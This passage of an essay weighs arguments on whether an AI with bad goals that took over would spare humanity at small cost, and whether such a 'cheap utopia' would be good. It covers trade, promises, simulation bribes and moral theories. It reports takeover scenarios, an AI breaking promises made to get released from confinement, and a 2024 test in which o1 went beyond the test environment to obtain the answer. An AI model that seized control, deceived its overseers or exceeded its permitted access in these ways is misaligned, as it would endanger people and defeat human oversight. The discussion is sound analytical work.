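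Yudkowsky expects an AI to have at least one goal of that kind. He argues that if training gave it a hundred different desires, more energy would probably always satisfy at least one a little better. He doesn't expect easygoing AIs to solve the problem. They would be less profitable, so companies would go on to build others, and an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. As an example of what training produces, he describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way into the system that hosted the test, started the program itself and had it print the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it will produce a desire for unlimited energy.

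Humans might not be the only candidates for an AI's charity. One reader imagines the hundredth version of an AI asking why humans should get a planet when the 99 versions before it would like one too. The sunlight for a hundred Earths would still be less than one part in 20 million of the Sun's output, so 99 more claimants would hardly matter. Humans also differ from most possible beneficiaries because they already exist. An AI that wants to use Earth has to do something about the people living there, while it can ignore a species it never created.

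Another reader argues that an AI could care about humans a little but not enough to keep them alive. Air, soil and a mild climate are free today because Earth already provides them. If machines were taking Earth apart, each person would need a place in an artificial habitat, and an AI that would pay a dollar for somebody's survival might not pay for the habitat.

### Kindness people would not recognise

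Soares's other main objection is that an AI, like the dog owners in the earlier comparison, might care about people and still want to change them. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. People who preserved a wild landscape might also want to end the suffering of its animals, and it would then no longer be the original wilderness. Soares wouldn't consider humanity spared if what survived was an improved imitation of it.

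An AI that sincerely wanted to satisfy people's preferences could still go wrong. To give a baby what it wants, for example, the AI would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. If the AI granted people's wishes exactly as they made them, perhaps only the most careful people would remain alive and well.

Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary kindness sound more exotic than it is. He argued that most people who tried to help another species, and found that it hated what they were doing, would stop and try something else, even without a complete theory of what the species would want after ideal reflection. Soares answered that the species might agree to each small change and end up as something it would have rejected at the start.

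By the end of the exchange, Soares gave slightly more weight to the possibility that an AI with badly chosen goals would warp existing people in some direction it preferred instead of killing them. That could be better or worse than extinction, but it wouldn't be a cheap utopia.

An AI might also care about humanity without caring about the people now alive. Nesov points out that a sufficiently stingy AI could let everyone die and later restart the species from genetic data and the contents of the internet, which would preserve humanity's future using very few resources.

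### Trade and promises

An AI with no kindness might still give people a share if it gained something by doing so, most obviously through trade. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. On their own, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If the more productive country specialises in buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45.

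Ricardo's law shows that two countries both gain from trading compared with not trading, but it doesn't compare trading with taking the other country's land. If an AI can produce more from a piece of land than its human owners would ever give it in trade, it gains more by seizing the land than by trading, provided the owners can't fight back. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could do useful work but were often sent to the glue factory once cars had made that work worth less than their hay. Soares adds that a capable enough AI could rearrange the atoms of its human trading partners into better trading partners.

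People might release a confined AI in return for a promise to give them a share of the universe. Once the AI was in control, it would gain a little more by breaking the promise. Some theories of rational choice say that it should keep the promise anyway, because people wouldn't have released an AI that was going to break it. Soares replies that this would be true only if people could tell beforehand whether an AI would keep its promise. If they were guessing, they would have released it either way, so it would gain nothing by keeping the promise.

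An AI might also spare humans to make a good impression on other AIs. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that it may one day meet other powerful AIs, who would be wary of dealing with something that had killed its own creators. Another reader objects that those AIs might see humans as no more able to make agreements than rocks, and so might not see killing them as a betrayal. A third answers that an AI that attacks whoever can't retaliate has still shown something about itself. If sparing humans took only a billionth of the AI's resources, even a modest chance of improving its reputation might be enough reason to do it. But this argument depends on the AI expecting to meet other AIs and expecting them to care about its record.

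### Simulations and distant parties

In one proposal, civilisations that kept control of their AIs could run simulations in which an AI believes it has just taken over a planet, and reward the AIs that spare the inhabitants. An AI that really had taken over wouldn't know whether it was in such a simulation. Matolcsi (2024) writes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that Rolf Nelson suggested this on a mailing list in 2007, and that Bostrom later discussed a version of it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

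Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that it is in a simulation. Sparing humans earns it a reward W if it is, and costs it s if it is not, with both measured as shares of a universe. It should spare them if

q × W > (1 − q) × s

If s is a billionth and the reward is a millionth, q has to be only a little over 0.1%. Christiano thinks humans would gladly give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive, so survivors could make such offers.

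Soares objects that the simulators would have many other things to spend their resources on, and he sees no reason why saving this particular species should come first. They would also have to work out what each AI wanted and provide it, and one might want paperclips while another wanted giant gold obelisks. Finally, if humanity nearly always loses control, the few branches of history in which it succeeds would have very many failed branches to rescue. He compares this to asking healthy people to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker.

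The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because each rescue takes so little. If only 1% of civilisations keep control, and saving each of the others takes a billionth of a universe, the successful ones would give up about a ten-millionth of what they own. Even if only one in a million succeeded, they would give up about 0.1%. The insurance could also appeal to civilisations that don't yet know which group they will be in.

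The objection about knowing what to offer is harder to answer, as is the possibility that an AI ignores such arguments. Some simulators might also reward the opposite behaviour. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens, but says those people would then owe their lives to the aliens' compassion, not to the AI. Relying on this now would mean risking everyone's life on aliens who may not exist.

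### When sparing people means delay or danger

Most of these tiny shares are fractions of what an AI would eventually own. At the start it would own much less, and all its activity would be on Earth, where people live. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth are more likely to kill people than collectors around the Sun. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt's estimate is similar.

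The earlier arithmetic for rival economies gives delays in that range. If an economy doubled every year and had just covered the land with solar panels, supplying people with 80 terawatts would set it back about a week. If it also had to leave them a third of the land, the total delay would be roughly seven months.

How much an AI would lose from a delay depends on what it wants. Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach and that the expansion of the universe puts one out of reach every few years. If "a few" means three, a month's delay would lose less than one part in 100 billion of the galaxies. But an AI that valued results 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose one part in 1,200 of their value, so it would have to care about people about a hundred million times as much to accept the delay. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from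 a slow takeover and would be more willing to make a deal with humans.

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by waiting, but one that waited while its rivals didn't might fall behind. If their economies doubled every year, a month's delay would leave it only 6% smaller than a rival that had been its equal. If they doubled every ten days, the fastest rate in Binder's estimates for solar power, the same delay would leave it an eighth of its rival's size. Faster growth would therefore make a truce that protected people both more valuable and harder to arrange.

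People could also be a threat to the AI. A weak AI might kill many of them to win control, or make threats and carry them out. Soares argues that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman disagrees, at least about an AI that is already strong. He says that assigning several superintelligent police to each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

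Greenblatt has tried to combine these considerations into an estimate. If AIs with bad goals take over, he thinks there is an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small motive is enough. Together, these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill or alter people, he expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

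He describes these as low-effort notes, and the answer depends heavily on the first number, the chance that AIs would care at least a little. A reader who accepted much of his reasoning put that chance at only 10–15%. If it is 15% instead of 85%, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from about 70% to 12%.

### Keeping a share among machines

People would also have to keep any share they received. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well, such as one where humans get 0.01% of everything. The hard part is making the arrangement last when machines outnumber humans and think faster. Before anyone has won, both sides might accept a compromise to avoid a fight or because they are unsure which moral view is right, but afterwards the stronger side no longer has to fear losing.

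They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. This commitment would have to pass between generations with very few losses. If 0.01% of minds lost it in each generation and never regained it, committed minds would become a minority after about 6,900 generations. That would take more than 170,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but 133 years if owners replaced digital minds every week. The committed minds could check their successors and correct any drift, but humans would probably be too slow to do the checking.

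People could also lose their share without anyone breaking the rules. One of Yudkowsky's readers asks how a society could respect dogs' property rights when nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a sale. Humans who traded freely with superintelligences might similarly sign away everything they owned within days. The reader suggests accepting this and paying everyone a basic income, so that no mistake would be permanent. A trust that people couldn't sell would offer the same protection. Both arrangements are a little paternalistic, and somebody would still have to stop the machines from rewriting the terms.

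Shulman and Bostrom cite as a moral precedent the minorities that societies protect even though supporting them is expensive: the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The human examples all have relatives, votes or a constitution on their side, while the rhinos have none of these and survive only where people guard them from poachers. Humans might be closer to the rhinos' position, unless they had lived and worked with digital minds long enough for the machines to see them as members of the same society.

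## Whether cheap good lives would make a good future

Suppose the controller gives people the required share and they keep it. Billions of people then have good lives, while the rest of the resources go to something else. That would be a huge improvement on the present, but it could still fall far short of what was possible.

### Common-sense utopia

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a future much like this one, which they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future might have only a small fraction of the value of the best one we could achieve.

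They measure such fractions with gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is exactly as good as the second for certain. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best feasible future, one at least as good as 99.99% of the futures that might happen, has a value of 1. If common-sense utopia were worth 0.1, having it for certain would be as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

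Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?* accepts that intuition strongly favours the utopia, but argues that the intuition is mistaken. This claim about value doesn't mean that anyone should take the gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that it may be very wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf, even for a more valuable prospect.

Part of their argument is that a rich and contented society could go wrong in many ways. It might treat digital minds as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural. It might fill the world with bliss when friendship and knowledge also matter, or pursue friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. The inhabitants might never notice these mistakes, especially if they had designed their children to be satisfied. On most of these questions, every option is a disaster according to some reasonable moral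 view.

A single mistake can remove most of a future's value because their model multiplies several scores between 0 and 1 to get that value. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a value of only 0.07. If five scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 0.03 and the best in a thousand is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

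The argument depends mostly on multiplying the scores rather than adding them. Forethought defends multiplying with the example of someone who has everything except good mental health, whose life may be closer to the average life than to the best. The example is convincing for depression, because depression spoils everything else. But a ban on some exquisite pleasure that nobody had ever felt would leave the other good things intact, so adding the scores seems more appropriate in that case.

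### If value rises in step with resources

Unlike the argument from mistakes, another of Forethought's arguments assumes that more resources always mean more value, because it concerns linear views such as total utilitarianism. Forethought estimates that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies, about five times as many as Nesov estimates. On such views, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would therefore achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Common-sense utopia could be far smaller than that society. A hundred billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need about three trillionths of the Sun's output.

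Using every galaxy wouldn't be enough either. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses of resources to be far more valuable than the rest, just as a few fortunes and cities are far larger than the rest. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But if the best use of a galaxy is a hundred times as good as supporting ordinary happy people, a universe full of ordinary happy people is worth 1% as much as the best possible universe.

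On a linear view, the main attraction of the cheap utopia hypothesis is also a problem, because the smaller the share of resources people need, the smaller the part of the total value their lives can provide. If good lives take 0.001% of resources, the value of the future depends almost entirely on what happens to the other 99.999%.

### The case for a limit on value

Linear views rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guarantee of common-sense utopia in our own solar system, which many people find absurd. One way to avoid this ranking is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. If a few planets of good lives get most of the way to that limit, a cheap utopia could be nearly as good as any other future.

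Forethought argues that such a limit is hard to set without creating other problems. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total, because the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is then linear in practice. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view can prefer one option even when another gives the universe a better chance of reaching any given level of value.

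A view that limits total value also has to combine good and bad. Suppose it sets a separate limit for each, and that a utopia around one star gets halfway to the upper limit. An equally large hell would then get halfway to the lower one. If people filled all 10²² stars within reach with flourishing lives, but used one part in 10²² of the resources to cause suffering, the suffering would amount to one star's worth and cancel half of the possible value.

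Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids that result, because one star's worth of suffering is then trivial compared with so much happiness. But a universe with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would then have zero value, and adding a single small utopia would make it mostly great.

These results count against simple formulas meant to cover everything from one planet to 10²² stars. They are a weaker reason to think that a modest utopia with almost no suffering is far from the best future. Someone could reasonably be more confident that such a utopia is close to the best than that any formula correctly values a mix of happy and miserable galaxies.

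A newer proposal, MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), bases the limit on variety. It suggests that an experience adds less value when many very similar ones already exist. MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. More current brightens a region only up to a point, so a better world has to light more of the wheel. This gives a reason to stop accepting gambles on ever larger populations at ever longer odds, since the extra lives would eventually be near-copies of existing ones.

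A cheap utopia would not come close to this limit. MacAskill thinks reaching it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. But variety could let people produce a large share of the value with a small share of the resources. Suppose, as in his toy example, that x units of resources spent on one kind of experience are worth x / (x + 1). If machines spend 9,999 units on copies of a single blissful mind, those copies are worth 0.9999. If people split one unit equally among ten very different kinds of life, those lives are worth about 0.91 in total. People would then produce nearly half the value with 0.01% of the resources.

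The badness of suffering may saturate too, which is a difficulty for this view. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that, if the relevant kinds of bliss and torment were already common enough, it could be good to send countless people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat a sweet. MacAskill considers his view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

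Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them, but the result depends on how much is at stake on each view. Forethought gives the example of three equally likely views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views. If all three have the same amount at stake, the average is 0.53, so the utopia is slightly better than a coin toss between the best future and extinction. But if the best future mattered a thousand times as much on the linear view as on the others, the utopia would be worth only 0.2% of the best future.

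Moorhouse and MacAskill think the linear view should have more at stake. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If every view always had equal stakes, that discovery should have cut the weight of linear views a billionfold in comparisons between choices of a fixed size, which seems absurd. But if the linear view's stakes grew with the universe, the discovery would have made it outweigh nearly every other view, which is not much more sensible.

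### What happens to the other 99.99%

Let people's share of resources be s, and let each unit they use produce one unit of value. Suppose a fraction f of the remaining resources goes to activities that cause suffering, and each unit used in this way does b units of harm. The suffering outweighs all the good lives if

f × b × (1 − s) > s

The next table shows how small f can be when people have 0.01% of resources. It uses Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative figure for what digital minds might cost to run. The last row also counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) roughly estimates that suffering should count four to ten times as heavily.

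| Minds that suffer | Harm per unit of resources (b) | Fraction of the rest that outweighs all the good lives |
|---|---|---|
| As expensive to run as humans | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 120 times cheaper | 120 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 120 times cheaper, and suffering counts ten times as much | 1,200 | 1 in 12 million |

Enough suffering to offset the good lives would take up a much smaller fraction of an economy that used the Sun's whole output. If suffering counted ten times as much as happiness, 800 million miserable digital minds would offset eight billion good lives. At 44 watts each, those minds would need one part in 10¹⁶ of the Sun's output, so an inspector who checked 99.9999% of the economy could easily miss them.

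Even if the controller isn't cruel, suffering can be a side effect, as it is for the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on factory farms every year. Forethought thinks their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains humans have made in well-being. Similarly, a controller might make its digital workers miserable just because contented ones were slightly less productive.

The same arithmetic also applies to happiness. If one part in 1.2 million of the remaining resources supported happy digital minds, they would add as much value as all the human lives. MacAskill expects missed chances to create good things to be more common than the creation of bad ones. Whether or not he is right, human lives would contribute very little to the total. On any view that adds up welfare, a controller who promised people a good life but promised nothing about the remaining resources would have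 left out the more important promise.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that humans can thrive without anyone producing lives worse than any human could have. They therefore think an agreement between people with different moral views should include measures against producing suffering very efficiently, even if those measures disadvantage humans somewhat. Such a rule seems easier to agree on than a plan for the best use of every galaxy, since it would conflict with few moral views.

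### The claims of super-beneficiaries

If the remaining resources support super-beneficiaries, the question is whether humans should have a share at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should give them everything and die out, unless humans are still useful. The same conclusion can follow if we value more than pleasure, because digital minds could also have deeper friendships, greater knowledge and more ambitious achievements than humans while using fewer resources.

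The most direct reply is that morality concerns people who exist. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson described this as a preference for making people happy over making happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there is a duty not to create them if they would harm existing humans. Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose the creation of beings with greater moral claims. On the person-affecting view, a cheap utopia for existing people would be close to ideal, and leaving the other stars empty would be no loss.

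A strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people reject. A milder version gives extra weight to the well-being of existing people. But if super-beneficiaries get 120 times as much well-being from each unit of resources, existing people's well-being would have to count more than 120 times as much to justify giving them the unit instead.

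The reply also fails once super-beneficiaries exist, because their interests then count like those of any other existing people. Digital minds could live faster on more hardware, so those that already exist could use almost unlimited resources without creating anyone new. Even a person-affecting view would then support their claim to those resources.

Some people hold that there is strong reason to avoid creating bad lives but none to create good ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some versions of this view also require the future as a whole to contain at least as much happiness as suffering. On those versions, if the future were going to contain many bad lives, society might have to create a great many happy minds to offset them, so a small human future might be less safe than the view seems to imply.

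Property rights provide another defence, since many people think that nobody has to give their property to whoever would benefit most from it. But this protects humans only if they already own the property, and it would equally protect a controller who owned everything. Humans might also claim that a community may favour its own members, as states do. That would be a reason to include the digital minds who worked with people every day, perhaps ahead of human strangers on the other side of the world.

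Dividing resources is attractive partly because it doesn't require any of these replies to be right. Suppose someone is almost sure that super-beneficiaries should have everything but thinks there is some chance that humans should come first. Giving humans 0.01% of resources loses 0.01% of the value on the first view. In an economy a million times larger, the same share achieves about a third of the possible value on the second view, even with logarithmic preferences. If both views have equal stakes, the division is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the human-centred view has more than about a 0.03% chance of being right.

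The stakes may not be equal. If a million times as much were at stake on the utilitarian view, the human-centred view would need a probability of over 99% to justify the same gift. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling moral uncertainty would give super-beneficiaries everything, even if that probably wasn't the best use of resources. They find it more plausible to set something aside for humans. Someone who thinks some resources should go to what each moral theory recommends will agree with them, while someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes may not.

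### Depending on another's goodwill

A future can also be objectionable for reasons unrelated to how much well-being it contains. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind.

He relies on the republican theory of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, which says that people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices "on an arbitrary basis", meaning without having to take account of the other's interests or opinions. It doesn't have to interfere, or even want to. A slave whose master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind.

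On this account, a government can restrict its citizens without dominating them if they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it. Sparrow thinks that an AI that always asked people what they wanted before acting would still dominate them, because they couldn't stop it if it began to ignore them. People would be free only if the AI couldn't act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with that limit.

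Pettit's "eyeball test" for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. People who live on a controller's generosity would have good reason to flatter it, as Sparrow expects humans to do with a superintelligence. The same objection applies to human owners. On the republican account, someone who receives $1.3 million a year at another's discretion is no freer than someone who receives $13,000 on the same terms. If a good life has to include freedom in this sense, a generous controller can provide one only if it also gives up the power to take the gift back.

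Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since a good God would have the same power over us as a friendly AI. He thinks many people would rather reject one of its premises than accept this. In his main example, humans grow decadent and fearful and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. They succeed unless a friendly AI can act against their wishes and stop them. Luck prefers the future in which the AI stops them, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as possible, provided that those who would stop us for the right reasons still can.

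He also compares the AI to parents, who dominate their children and probably should. But children grow up, and courts can step in if parents abuse them, whereas nobody could step in against a superintelligence. His example of the aliens is more persuasive, but it supports only a power to prevent people from harming others, not a power over their income, homes and private lives. Anything strong enough to stop an interstellar war could probably control those too. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

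Domination also comes in degrees. People would depend less on any one controller if they owned land and machines, if several powers had to agree before anyone could take their property, or if they could leave one controller for another. A utopia with these protections could be much better by republican standards than one without them, even if both contained the same goods.

### A say and a fair share

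People with secure property might have no influence over anything beyond it. They could live very well while the controller filled a thousand galaxies with something they thought worthless or horrifying. Because the first settlers may claim almost all the resources that will ever be reachable, later generations might have nothing left to decide. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. If it must, a controller that chose the ideal use for every star would still have done wrong by choosing alone.

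A related complaint is about fairness. Nobody made the Sun or the stars, so it isn't obvious why whoever reaches them first should own them. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth had been the common property of the human race, and that landowners therefore owed everyone else a rent. He wanted a fund to pay each person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, as a right, not charity.

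His principle, applied to the Sun's output, would give each of eight billion people an equal share of 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Someone who received 10 kilowatts would have about one part in five trillion of that share. They might have everything they could use and still have a reasonable complaint, just as a rich heir can object when a sibling takes the whole estate.

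Not everyone accepts that people are owed equal shares. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that someone may take unowned resources as long as nobody ends up worse off than if those resources had stayed free for all to use. A cheap utopia would probably pass that test. An equal division could also turn out badly. Forethought warns that many resources might go to people who had no use for them, wasted them or used them to do harm. If digital minds counted as heirs, every new copy would reduce everyone's share.

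These problems with how people would use an equal share don't show that the controller should have the whole inheritance. People could own it jointly, earn an income by renting it to whoever would use it best, and keep a say in its use by attaching conditions such as a ban on creating minds that suffer.

### Compared with what

Some people would happily accept much less. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would like machines to look after them the way a family looks after its pet. A more careful defence of the cheap utopia compares it with the alternatives. Many of today's poorest people live under governments they can't remove. They already depend on other people's goodwill and get very little from it. For them, a rich life that a controller could end at any time would still be an enormous gain, with little loss of independence. A prosperous citizen of a secure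 democracy would give up more independence.

It matters whether people can refuse superintelligence. Luck compares developing it to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, sensible people would not board. Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion and wants to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. But if someone is going to build it regardless, everyone is already on the plane, and surviving a hijacking is better than crashing.

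How a guaranteed cheap utopia compares with the future we should otherwise expect depends again on how value relates to resources. MacAskill illustrates his argument with an 80% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe and a future that is then a tenth as good as the best feasible one, figures he describes as close to his own views. If the best feasible future is worth 1, these figures give an expected value of 0.08, and anyone who accepts them should prefer a guaranteed cheap utopia if it is worth more than that. It would be worth ten times as much on a bounded view that values it at 0.8, but only 1/800 as much on a linear view that values it at 0.0001.

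Even people who would accept the bargain needn't treat it as final. MacAskill suggests aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions through careful reflection. Good lives for everyone could be part of that, provided nobody had yet permanently committed the other resources. People would give up much more if they had to surrender any claim to the rest to get their share. Those with satiable preferences might gladly sign such an agreement, since they would have no personal use for more resources, but it would also bind every later generation and any minds the controller later created.
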